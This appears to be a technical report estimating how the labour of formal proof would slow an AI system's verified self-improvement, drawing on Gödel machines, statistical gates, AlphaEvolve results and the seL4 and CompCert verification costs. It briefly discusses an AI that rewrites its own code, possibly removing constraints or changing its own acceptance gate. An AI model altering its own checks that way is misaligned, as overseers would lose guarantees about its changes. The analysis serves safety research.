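# Formal verification effort as a limit on the speed of verified self-improvement

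## What verified self-improvement is and what a proof of software involves

Verified self-improvement is a proposed way for an AI system to change its own software while keeping the properties its builders care about. The system adopts a change only after a computer has checked a mathematical proof that the new version meets a stated requirement. Engineers have long used the underlying technique, formal verification, to prove that a chip multiplies correctly, or that a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) preserves the behaviour of every program it translates. A proof covers all of a program's inputs, while tests run it on only a sample of them.

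Such proofs have required much expert labour. Cook writes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that producing machine-verifiable proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. An AI system that had to prove every change might therefore improve far more slowly than one that only ran tests. The slowdown would depend on which changes need a proof, how much effort each proof takes and how long the rest of the work takes.

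### One turn of the loop

A verification-gated loop is an improvement loop in which a system adopts a change only after a machine-checked proof that the change meets a stated requirement. A change that an AI system has made shows what this would involve. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to propose program variants and keeps the best, sped up routines that compute on encrypted data using Google's TPU chips. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), it cut the time for one routine, which rotates encrypted values, from 4,854 to 3,714 microseconds. Changes in that project had to pass hidden tests, which used fixed encrypted inputs with known expected outputs. In a verification-gated loop, the same change would go through five steps.

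1. The system proposes the faster routine.
2. A person or a program writes down what must hold, for instance that on every permitted input the new routine returns the same output as the old one. This formal statement is the specification.
3. The system searches for a proof that the new routine meets the specification.
4. A small checking program goes through the proof line by line and accepts or rejects it.
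5. If the checker accepts, the new routine replaces the old one and the next turn starts from there. If the search runs out of time, the old routine stays, even if the new one was in fact correct.

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that the checker verifies every step of a proof, whether a human or a machine built it, so nobody has to trust the proposer or the prover, however often they fail.

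Some gates contain a proof but fall outside the definition because the proof doesn't cover the proposed change itself. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a working loop in which machine checking shows that the gate's decisions follow five rules for all 72 inputs it can receive. The loop uses testing to determine whether a proposed change is an improvement, and a small model's held-out accuracy rose from 20% to 70% this way.

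People usually want a proof, even where tests seem good enough, because small risks add up. A test gate occasionally lets a bad change through, and a system that modifies itself a million times gives it a million chances to do so. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, quantified this risk in a simplified model where safe and unsafe changes overlap in whatever features a classifier can measure. If the gate may let through only one bad change over a million proposals, the best possible classifier can pass only about 87 good changes, while a gate that accepts only changes proven safe passes about 500,000. The 500,000 figure assumes that the prover succeeds on half of the good changes. The model also counts proposals, not hours, so it leaves out the time the proofs would take.

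### The Gödel machine

The purest version of verified self-improvement is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003). It is a program that rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how formal statements can refer to themselves.

A Gödel machine starts with two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other is a proof searcher. The searcher works from a list of axioms that describe what each hardware instruction does, what the machine knows about its environment, the machine's own initial code, and a utility function, the quantity the machine has to maximise. In the typical case the utility is the expected sum of all rewards r from the present moment to the end of the machine's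 life T:

u = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) ]

The searcher produces pairs, each made up of a candidate rewrite and an attempted proof. It can lengthen a proof only through a few built-in instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so an invalid step cannot get in. A checking instruction compares the latest line of the proof with a fixed pattern, which Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

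u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the present program and go on searching)

When the two match, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace anything, including the searcher. The right-hand side already accounts for every better rewrite that the searcher might find later, so if the axioms are consistent, running a rewrite that passes is better than waiting for another.

Schmidhuber acknowledged that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some real improvements have no proof. He also remarked that a realistic machine gains nothing from improvements whose usefulness it cannot prove within its limited time and memory, which is the more relevant limit here.

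Schmidhuber's search procedure shows how tight that limit can be. It tries small proof-generating programs and gives each a share of the running time in proportion to a prior probability P. If some program would find the proof in f steps, the whole search takes on the order of f/P steps. Suppose the program needed is 20 instructions long and each instruction is one of ten equally likely kinds. Then P is 10⁻²⁰. If f is a million steps, the search needs about 10²⁶, which would take a computer running at a trillion steps a second about three million years. Schmidhuber could treat 1/P as a constant because it does not grow with the difficulty of the theorem, and he expected rewrites of the searcher to reduce it. A language model trained on many existing proofs can better guess which proofs are likely, which raises P, and much of the case for cheap AI-written proofs depends on this increase.

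Some target theorems are easy to prove. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one subroutine of the proof searcher. Proving that the time saved outweighs the time lost in switching does not require calculating the machine's exact utility. He expected that a Gödel machine would often keep its searcher and speed up parts of it. He also offered a weaker target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine changes itself once it can prove that the change makes nothing worse. Engineers do something similar when they verify a behaviour-preserving optimisation, which makes a program faster or smaller without changing its outputs.

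For other kinds of changes, later projects kept the self-rewriting but dropped the proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that most changes cannot in practice be proved beneficial. For example, an extra testing tool may confuse a coding agent instead of helping it, depending on how the agent's underlying model was trained. They let an agent edit its own code and measured each new version on programming benchmarks, and its score on one of them, SWE-bench, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical certificate that caps the probability of ever accepting a change that is no improvement. A verification-gated loop can keep proof by dropping Schmidhuber's demand for a net benefit and proving something weaker, for example that the new code gives the same outputs in less time.

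A gate that accepts a change only when it comes with a proof will still reject some good changes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) calls a gate sound if it accepts only real improvements and complete if it accepts all of them. It proves that, for programs in general, no gate that always reaches a decision can be both. The proof constructs a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. A proof gate is sound relative to its specification, but incomplete. The burden of verification therefore includes the good changes the gate rejects as well as the hours spent on proofs that succeed.

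### The argument from chip design

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, reached a similar idea from engineering practice. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, drafted in 2006 and published by Oxford University Press in 2008, answers the objection that an AI able to edit its own code could remove any constraint its makers had put there. He replies that being able to remove a constraint does not give the AI a motive to do so. The remaining danger is that a system trying to keep its goals makes a mistake when it modifies itself.

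Chip designers face the same danger, since nobody can patch 155 million transistors after they leave the factory. They turned to formal proof. A human engineer chose the next lemma (an intermediate result), a complex theorem prover generated its formal proof, and a simple verifier checked the steps. Neither the engineer nor the prover could have managed alone, because humans make mistakes and the provers of the time could not search the huge number of possible steps. A proof of ten billion steps that has passed such a verifier is as reliable as a proof of ten, whereas a human reader who misjudged one step in a million would misjudge ten thousand. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might combine the engineer's and the prover's abilities when it modified its own code, and so keep its goals stable through a long series of changes.

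The argument is right that length does not make a checked proof less trustworthy, but it leaves out the effort of finding all ten billion steps. Its example also avoids the problem of specification, because everybody agrees what a multiplier should do. Kumar (2017), in slides on formal methods for AI, called proofs premature because specifications for AI were still unclear. The human part of the division of labour has meanwhile become optional in at least some fields. Cook points out that OpenAI posted a machine-checkable proof along with the readable one when it announced its result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid dynamics.

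### Proving a few lines of code

A very small program is enough to show what "proving software correct" means. Suppose a system contains a routine that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, and that it finds a shortcut:

```
slow(0)     = 0
slow(n + 1) = slow(n) + (n + 1)

fast(n)     = n × (n + 1) / 2
```

For n = 1,000,000, the old version performs a million additions and the new one performs three operations. The one-line specification is that fast(n) = slow(n) for every whole number n ≥ 0.

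Testing cannot cover every n, so the proof uses induction, which splits the theorem into proof goals, statements that must each be proved to establish the main one. The first goal is the starting case, fast(0) = slow(0), which holds because both sides are 0. The second is the step from n to n + 1. Assuming that fast(n) = slow(n), one has to show that n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, which is school algebra. A computer-checked proof also has to show that n(n + 1) is always even, because whole-number division drops any remainder. A textbook would skip this goal, but much of the labour in formal proof consists of such goals.

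People write these proofs in a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean. The assistant displays the open goals, and the user types commands called tactics, each of which closes a goal or breaks it into simpler ones. Slides from Lean (2026) compare tactics to moves in a game. The tactics build a complete proof in the background, and a small part of the assistant called the kernel checks every step, so a faulty tactic can waste time but cannot get a false theorem accepted.

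The theorem about fast and slow is true, but the program can still be wrong. A processor stores whole numbers in 64 bits and discards whatever does not fit. The shortcut multiplies before it halves, so the product overflows at n = 4,294,967,296, although the correct answer would have fitted. For that n, slow returns 9,223,372,039,002,259,456 and fast returns 2,147,483,648. The two agree for every smaller n, so a test suite that tried a million ordinary values would pass. The proof did not rule out this error because its model of arithmetic had no largest number. The specification, the kernel and the model of the hardware make up the trusted base, which must be right for a proof to mean what it appears to mean. If the model uses 64-bit arithmetic, the proof fails and exposes the bug. Halving whichever of n and n + 1 is even before multiplying fixes the program, but the proof must then change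 too.

Industrial examples have the same structure but are larger. The security firm zkSecurity shows a specification for an addition routine from Ethereum's virtual machine, the software that runs programs on that blockchain. The routine must add two 256-bit numbers and move a pointer by 32 so that one entry drops off the stack. The twenty lines of Lean that follow are there only for the kernel to check, so a reviewer needs to understand the specification but can skip those lines.

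### Hand-written proofs and solvers

In a proof assistant, the user guides the argument. The two best-known verified programs, the operating-system kernel seL4 and the C compiler CompCert, were verified this way. An SMT-based verifier such as Dafny or Verus shifts most of that work to an automatic solver. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula about numbers, arrays and similar objects can be true. The programmer annotates the code with what each routine requires and guarantees, the tool turns the annotations into proof goals, and the solver tries to prove them without further help.

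Suppose the summing routine is a loop that keeps a running total s while a counter i rises from 0 to n. The programmer supplies the invariant s = i(i + 1)/2, a statement that holds on every pass. The solver must confirm that the invariant holds before the loop starts, that each pass preserves it, and that it gives the right answer when i reaches n. The programmer writes one line, while the user of a proof assistant might write ten.

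Relying on a solver gives the programmer less control. The solver may run out of time without showing whether the claim is false or just hard to prove, and the programmer then has to guess which hint would help. Even the invariant above multiplies i by itself, and no procedure can settle every case in whole-number arithmetic with multiplication. The solver and the translation into its language must also be trusted, whereas a proof assistant relies on a much smaller kernel. The two approaches are becoming less distinct. Lean 4.22 introduced grind, an automation tool modelled on SMT solvers, which combines case analysis with built-in procedures for arithmetic. Lean's kernel still checks the proofs it produces.

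### What a reader has to estimate

If a successor keeps the same logic, the same kernel checks its proofs, so the standard of proof does not fall from one generation to the next. This report is about how much effort those proofs take. Whether a system can trust its own logic, or rely on a more powerful successor that it can reason about only abstractly, is a separate problem that Kumar proposed to study with formal methods.

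Six quantities decide how far proof would slow a verification-gated loop.

- The share of improvements that anyone can state as theorems. A faster routine with the same outputs qualifies. An agent that writes better code mostly does not, and the loop has to forgo such a change or admit it on weaker evidence.
- The cost of the first proof, which covers the software as it stands before the loop has made a single change.
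- The cost of each later proof. The 64-bit repair to the summing routine altered one line and forced a return to the proof; in a large system one altered line can disturb many proofs, or none.
- The human work on specifications. It remains even if machines write every proof, because a person has to decide what the software should do and notice when the formal statement misses it.
- The checking time. Schmidhuber expected verifying a finished proof to be very quick, but the loop pays for it again with every candidate.
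- The time the rest of the loop takes to come up with a change, train or build the new version, run experiments and put the result into service. If an experiment takes a week and the proof takes a day, and the two can run side by side, the proof adds nothing to the calendar.

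## Sorting improvements by whether a theorem can be stated

A verification-gated loop can require a proof only where somebody can state the theorem. AI developers make three kinds of change, and the theorem is much easier to state for some than for others. Behaviour-preserving optimisations leave a program's outputs the same. Bounded-error changes, such as storing numbers with fewer digits, alter the outputs by an amount that a theorem can bound. Experimental changes, such as new model architectures, training data or training recipes, are meant to make the model better at its tasks, and developers find out whether they do by trying them.

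### Optimisations that leave the outputs the same

For a behaviour-preserving optimisation the theorem is new(x) = old(x) for every permitted input x, so the old program serves as the specification.

Matrix multiplication is the clearest case. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications by the textbook method. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 shortcut twice reduces this to 49. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system of that name found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Each of the 48 steps multiplies a weighted sum of entries from one matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the other, and the 16 entries of the answer are weighted sums of those 48 products. The method is correct if the weights satisfy 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations, which a computer can check in under a second. The search steered the weights towards whole and half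 numbers so that the equations could hold exactly.

Several of AlphaEvolve's changes to Google's own systems need no new theorem, because the evolved code only chooses among options that are all correct. One change was to a kernel, a small program that does the heavy arithmetic on an accelerator chip, in this case Google's TPU. The kernel multiplies large matrices by cutting them into blocks that fit into fast memory. AlphaEvolve rewrote only the rule that picks the block size, which affects the running time but, apart from rounding, not the product. Its rule for Borg, the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, ranks only machines on which Borg has already found enough room. Compilers make similar choices, such as whether to replace a function call with a copy of the function's code. Once somebody has proved that every option is correct, the rule for choosing can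 change any number of times without a further proof.

Other optimisations rewrite the computation itself. AlphaEvolve edited the low-level code for FlashAttention, a GPU kernel central to most language models, and made it up to 32.5% faster. The system compared each candidate with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. A verification-gated loop would need a machine-checked proof instead of the experts' confirmation.

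"The same outputs" also needs a careful definition on real hardware, because computers round after every floating-point operation. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A new kernel that adds the same numbers in a different order can therefore differ from the old one in the last digits. A specification that required identical bits would reject it, so for much numerical code the useful theorem bounds the difference.

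### Changes with a provable error bound

Here the theorem is |new(x) − old(x)| ≤ ε for every permitted x, where ε is the largest error the developer will tolerate. Lowering numerical precision is the standard example. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 significant binary digits, so rounding changes it by at most one part in 2²⁴ (about 17 million). The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in AI training, keeps 8 digits, so rounding can change a number by up to one part in 256.

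Most of a neural network's running time goes to adding up products. Suppose a program adds up 4,096 of them. If it rounds only the inputs to 16 bits and keeps the running total in 32, each product is off by at most about 0.8%, and the additions contribute at most about another 0.02%. The developer can then prove that the total error stays below 1% of the combined size of the products. If the running total is also in 16 bits, each addition can be off by one part in 256, and the standard worst-case bound for 4,096 additions is larger than the sum itself. The theorem has to cover that worst case, even though the real error may be far smaller because roundings partly cancel.

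Proof assistants already have libraries for floating-point arithmetic. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) cites Flocq and VCFloat2, both for Rocq.

An error bound is much easier to prove for one routine than for a whole model. A language model gives every possible next word a score. If no score moves by more than ε, the top choice cannot change as long as its lead is greater than 2ε, so the theorem is useful for some inputs but not for those where the top scores are close. Errors also pass from layer to layer, and if each of 80 layers could at worst double the error it receives, the bound would grow by a factor of 2⁸⁰, about 10²⁴. A developer who lowers numerical precision can prove the bound for the routine but still has to test the model.

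### Proving correctness and measuring speed

The Gödel machine's target theorem is much stronger than either of these, because it requires that switching to the new program yields more utility than keeping the old one and continuing to search. For the rule that picks block sizes, proving this would take the algebra that shows the kernel is correct, plus a model of the chip's memory, a forecast of how often future training runs will use the kernel, and an account of what else the proof searcher might have found in the meantime. Schmidhuber's axioms include such forecasts. In one of his examples, a theorem gives a probability above 998/1000 that a certain input will arrive within 15,597 time steps. Axioms of that sort would be very hard to write for a data centre.

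One of the instructions in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine reads part of the machine's memory and adds what it finds to the proof as a theorem. Schmidhuber includes it because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output. A measured running time could enter a proof this way, but it would be a fact about one run, and a claim about future runs would need a further axiom connecting them to that run.

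A verification-gated loop can prove that a new kernel gives the right outputs, then time the old and new versions on real hardware and keep the faster one, without proving anything about speed. Proof is more important for correctness because a wrong kernel can damage every model trained with it, while a misleading timing only leaves the system slightly slower until somebody times the kernel again. Developers also want speed on typical inputs, which they can estimate well from a sample, whereas testing a sample could miss a correctness bug that affects one input in billions.

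There is still a case for proving benefit. Schmidhuber pointed out that some behaviours cannot be tested, because testing their lifelong value would use up the machine's life, and that a proof could replace the test. This would matter for changes whose effects take years to appear, but the proof would need axioms that describe those years correctly.

### How much progress each kind of change brings

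Nobody has measured the shares directly, but AlphaEvolve's results suggest how much behaviour-preserving optimisations can save. Its block-size rule sped up one matrix multiplication kernel by 23% and cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main language model, by 1%. The kernel therefore took up about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only that much. The Borg rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

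The results in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) are broader. In two days the system found better rules for deciding which data to drop from fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. It also suggested compiler strategies that reduced the storage space software needs by nearly 9%. Google DeepMind gave no new figure for Gemini's training time, but the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. That model also improved in quality, so its outputs must have changed, and at least part of the gain came from an experimental change.

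For total algorithmic progress, the best comparison comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability C, and related it to the number of arithmetic operations F used in training:

C = k · ln F + b

The slope k is the gain from more computation, and b is the quality of everything else in the model. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe, and got 0.168 on average. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The range for this factor is 1 to 50, mostly because the three families gave different slopes.

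With the requirement falling by a factor of 6 a year, AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini equals about two days of ordinary algorithmic progress, and a doubling like Klarna's equals about four and a half months.

The two numbers measure different things, however. F counts operations, not seconds. A faster kernel does the same operations in less time, and lower precision makes each operation faster, but neither reduces F. The sixfold figure therefore comes almost entirely from experimental changes, while the provable ones help by letting developers run more operations in the same time.

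Ho and colleagues' estimates give a rough upper limit on the share of progress that comes from behaviour-preserving and bounded-error changes. They found that frontier capability rises by about 0.55 units a year, of which about 0.3 would remain if training computation stayed fixed. The other 0.25, or 45%, comes from more computation. Developers get that by buying more and better chips as well as by speeding up their software, so the two kinds of change together account for less than 45%, and probably much less. Ho and colleagues' range for the algorithmic part runs from 0.1 to 0.5, which would put the limit at 82% or 9% respectively. On the central estimate, a loop that adopted only provable changes would give up more than half of recent progress.

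### Proofs about small neural networks

Researchers have tried to extend proof to experimental changes by proving properties of trained networks. Most of this work concerns local robustness, meaning that a small change to one input does not change the network's answer. Gross and colleagues worked on overall accuracy, which is closer to what a self-improvement loop would need.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 very small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy. The theorem is that a given model's accuracy over all possible inputs is at least b. The proof consists of a general argument that a certain calculation on a model's weights never overestimates its accuracy, and a run of that calculation on the given model. They measured the proof's length by the number of operations in the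 run.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also approximate parts of the network | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick that tightens the approximation | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs rely on knowing how the models work. Gross and colleagues inspected the weights and found that the models give exponentially more attention to larger numbers and then copy the number they attend to most. The three-number strategy uses the fact that if a one-layer transformer of this type is right on every sequence built from the input's largest number, its last number and one other, the transformer is right on the input itself. The shortest proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations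 and assume the worst about whatever the approximations leave out.

Later proofs take little extra work here. The general argument holds for any model of the same design, so a retrained model needs only a new run of the calculation, and the same strategies worked on all 151 models. Larger networks are harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and inputs 1,000 words long, the number of possible inputs has 4,699 digits, which rules out running the model on all of them. The three-number strategy needs about 10²⁰ operations at those sizes, because its operation count grows only with the cube of the vocabulary and the square of the input length. That is feasible, but the argument covers only one layer.

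Worst-case assumptions compound as more matrices are multiplied, much as they do for rounding. Gross and colleagues simplified each of three matrices in turn and assumed the worst about how the leftover errors would combine. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude above the real error, which made the accuracy guarantee useless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors cancel, and they suggest settling for guarantees about the typical case as one way around the problem.

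A gate would need tighter bounds than these, because it can prove that a new model beats the old one only if the new model's guaranteed accuracy exceeds the old model's actual accuracy. A guarantee of 70% for a model that scores 99.92% can't show that it beats one that scores 99.8%. Later work hasn't turned the method into a gate. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which lists two follow-ups to Gross and colleagues, treats compact proofs as a way to grade researchers' explanations of a network, because a better explanation gives a shorter proof and a tighter bound.

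### The Statistical Gödel Machine

The Statistical Gödel Machine keeps the gate but replaces the proof with a certificate that works like a betting record. The system runs the old and new versions on the same freshly drawn example and takes the difference X between their scores, a number from −1 to 1. An imaginary gambler starts with a fortune of 1 and bets on the new version, so each example multiplies the fortune by 1 + λX. With λ = 0.2, a difference of 1 in favor of the new version adds 20% to the fortune, and a difference of 1 against it removes 20%. The gate adopts the change when the fortune reaches 1/α. If the change is no improvement, the fortune does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often the system checks it.

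To cap the total risk at δ over any number of changes, Wu and colleagues give the k-th test the share α = δ/(k(k + 1)). Since 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the shares of infinitely many tests add up to exactly δ. With δ = 5%, the first test gets 2.5% and the gambler must reach 40. The tenth gets 0.045%, and he must reach 2,200.

How much evidence this takes depends mainly on how small the improvement is. For a simpler test with a fixed number of examples n, Wu and colleagues show that a true gain of μ will pass with probability at least 1 − β if

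n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

For a gain of one percentage point and β = 10%, the first test needs at most about 236,000 paired examples, and the millionth at most about 995,000. The millionth test thus needs about four times as many examples as the first, whereas a gain ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many.

Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 sequences of 40 proposed changes to the settings of a numerical integration routine. Adopting whatever looked better on a quick check let in at least one bad change in 76.5% of the sequences. The Statistical Gödel Machine adopted no bad changes and ended with slightly better settings, but it used 8.9 times as many evaluations. A plain 5% threshold on every test, with no overall budget, also let in no bad changes and used fewer evaluations than the Statistical Gödel Machine. In a second set of simulations, with noisy improvements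 of 0.10 and at most 512 observations per test, the Statistical Gödel Machine's gate would pass a real improvement 28.7% of the time at a 5% threshold, 4.6% of the time as the tenth test and 1.0% as the fortieth. No other test could have passed a real improvement more than 14.6% of the time as the tenth test.

They also tried it on a small but real learning problem, classifying images into 100 categories. The gate accepted a version trained further at a lower learning rate, which gained 11.9 percentage points in accuracy. It rejected the next candidate, which correctly classified 401 images that its parent got wrong but misclassified 405 that its parent got right. Training and development took 4.09 hours, and each of the two tests took about half a minute.

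Those tests took little compute because they compared finished models. A developer would usually want to keep the training recipe, though, and certifying a recipe takes far more compute because each observation is a pair of complete training runs, one with the old recipe and one with the new. Wu and colleagues' earlier experiments included 30 such pairs on a small image benchmark. The average gain was 2.22 points, but its lower bound was −66 points, and the 2026 revision of their paper no longer counts that result as certified. Frontier developers can't train a model thousands of times to approve one recipe.

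Evaluation can also be slow when it involves no training. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, built a coding agent with a gate based on the Statistical Gödel Machine, but left it out of the live runs on 52 real software problems because the gate took too long.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, found that a gate of this general type can also become unable to confirm improvements. They studied agents that edit their own prompts, tools and code while the underlying language model stays the same. Their rule requires a sufficient gain on tasks the agent used to fail and limits the change on tasks it used to pass. It can't confirm any further improvement once the agent's average score reaches 1 − (1 − Z)δ − ε, where Z is the failure rate, δ is now the allowed change on passed tasks, and ε is the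 total measurement error. For an agent that fails 8% of its tasks, with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.03, the ceiling is 0.924, so an agent that scores 0.92 has almost reached it. Their second rule measures each candidate's own losses and can confirm improvements above that ceiling, but near a perfect score the gains shrink and each one can be harder to confirm.

All of these guarantees assume that the gate stays fixed. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a change to the improvement mechanism means checking the old guarantees again. Wu and colleagues deal with this by putting the evaluator and the risk accounts where no proposed change can modify them. Proof is still useful in a loop that relies on experiments, because the gate is an ordinary program with a clear rule, and a faster version of it can be verified like any other behaviour-preserving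 optimisation. Changing what the gate counts as an improvement does not preserve its behaviour, and no theorem about the old gate can justify it.

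## Estimating the cost of a first proof from past projects

Before a verification-gated loop adopts its first change, somebody usually has to verify the software it starts from. Otherwise, a faster routine proven to match the old one would keep the old one's mistakes. Broader properties, such as a guarantee that one program can never overwrite another's memory, need a proof that covers the whole system. Since the mid-2000s, several teams have verified operating-system kernels and compilers, and their counts of lines and hours are the best evidence of how much work a first proof takes when people write it.

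### What the seL4 proof cost

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it keeps only the most basic functions of an operating system, such as memory protection and message passing, and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. In July 2009 a team at the Australian research institute NICTA finished proving in Isabelle that the kernel's C code behaves only as a formal specification allows. The usual summary is 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years for about 8,500 lines of C. Those totals include machine-generated proofs and reusable tools, so they overstate what the kernel itself required.

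*seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, separately describes the two steps of the proof from specification to code. The abstract specification (4,900 lines) describes what each kernel call does, and the executable specification (13,000 lines) describes how. For example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any thread that is ready to run, while the executable one has it search through queues ordered by priority. The team first proved that the executable specification never does anything the abstract one forbids, which took 8 person-years and 110,000 lines of proof. Proving the same of the C code against the executable specification took 3 person-years and 55,000 lines. In total, the hand-written proof is 165,000 lines long and took about 11 person-years.

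The other 35,000 lines are framework, libraries and generated proofs. For example, one of the team's tools generates C code that packs several small values into one machine word, along with a proof for each piece of code. But *Proof Statistics*, the Trustworthy Systems research group's own summary page, describes all 200,000 lines as manually written, which may be one reason people still cite the larger figure.

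*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) accounts for the rest of the 20 person-years. About 9 went into tools and libraries, and about half a person-year into the two specifications. Designing and coding the kernel took another 2.2, bringing the project total to 22.7. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* gives 25 because it also counts exploratory work and models that the final proof did not use.

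For estimating the next project, the effort needed for a repeat matters more than any of these totals. The team expected that verifying a similar kernel with the same methods would take 6 person-years, or 8 including the kernel's development. A standard estimating tool gave 4 person-years for developing such a kernel without any proof. By these estimates, a team that already has the tools and experience needs about twice the normal effort to produce a verified kernel, while the first team needed more than five times. Calendar time matters too. The design and proof took more than four years, from April 2005 to July 2009, even with several people working in parallel.

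The team also compared its costs with conventional certification. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, has seven levels, and the industry's rule of thumb for the sixth is $1,000 per line of code, or $8.7 million for seL4's 8,700 lines. The 2014 paper by Klein and colleagues gives $362 a line for the whole seL4 project, about $3.1 million, and $127 a line for a repeat, about $1.1 million. It also corrects a typing error in the team's 2009 paper, which had put the certification cost at $10,000 a line. Klein's own figures are higher, at $700 a line for the project and about $230 for a repeat. Much of the gap comes from labour costs, which work out to roughly $240,000 per person-year in his figures and $140,000 in the 2014 paper's. He also conceded that the comparison with certification is not entirely fair. Common Criteria evaluations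 mostly address security properties, and verification is only one part of them.

Work on invariants took 80% of the effort in the first step, or more than 6 of its 8 person-years. In a kernel, these are properties that must hold after every call, such as that no two objects overlap in memory. Showing that the two specifications corresponded took the remaining 20%.

The work also changed the software. Klein and colleagues count about 500 changes to the two specifications during the first step, including 300 to the abstract one. About half of the changes fixed errors, and the rest made the proof easier. The second step exposed 144 errors in the C code, after early use and testing had found 16. The team considered its freedom to rearrange the code an important reason for its productivity. A developer verifying existing software without altering it would lose that advantage.

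Once the team had verified the kernel's full behaviour, further theorems took less effort, because the team could prove them about the short abstract specification and then transfer them to the code. Proving integrity, the property that a program can change only what it has permission to write, took 7.4 person-months. Proving confidentiality took about 41 person-months, nearly half of them spent on making the specification deterministic and repairing earlier proofs. The team estimated that proving confidentiality directly about the C code would have taken at least 20 person-years.

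### CompCert and its several ratios

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and his colleagues wrote and verified in Rocq. Its main theorem is that any assembly code the compiler produces behaves as the C program allows. The compiler's algorithms are written in Rocq's language, so they sit in the same body of text as the specification and the proof. Anyone calculating a proof-to-code ratio for CompCert first has to separate the three.

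Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* reports 42,000 lines, of which 14% (about 5,900 lines) are the compilation algorithms, 10% (4,200) are the specification, which defines what programs in the various languages mean, and 76% (31,900) are the correctness proof. That is 5.4 lines of proof per line of compiler. The ratio rises to 6.1 if the specification is counted with the proof, and to 7.1 if the compiler's own lines are counted as well.

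The size of the compiler also depends on the date. Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011) gives 50,000 lines and 4 person-years. The Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers* reports that by 2018 CompCert had grown to about 100,000 lines of "program and proof" and 6 person-years. Treating all 100,000 lines as proof and dividing by the compiler's 5,900 lines from the earlier count would give a ratio of 17, which is three times too high. Leroy's own papers also differ in scope. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) covers only the second half of the translation, from an intermediate language called Cminor to assembly code. The 42,000-line count is for a compiler that starts from a large subset of C.

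### Seven systems compared

Gernot Heiser, a member of the seL4 team, collected the sizes of six verified systems in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), on his blog microkerneldude. CertiKOS is another operating-system kernel, SeKVM is a hypervisor (a program that lets several operating systems share one machine), and Ironclad is a set of secure applications. The last two of the six are written in the programming language Rust, and Heiser leaves them unnamed to avoid singling out one paper for a common habit he is criticising. The table adds CompCert from Leroy's breakdown and gives sizes in thousands of lines.

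| System | Proof tool | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof per line of code | Proof per line of specification | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Isabelle | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 34 | 11 |
| CompCert | Rocq | 5.9 | 4.2 | 32 | 5.4 | 7.6 | 4 (2011 version) |
| CertiKOS | Rocq | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 68 | – |
| SeKVM | Rocq | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 14 | – |
| Ironclad | Dafny | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 9.5 | – |
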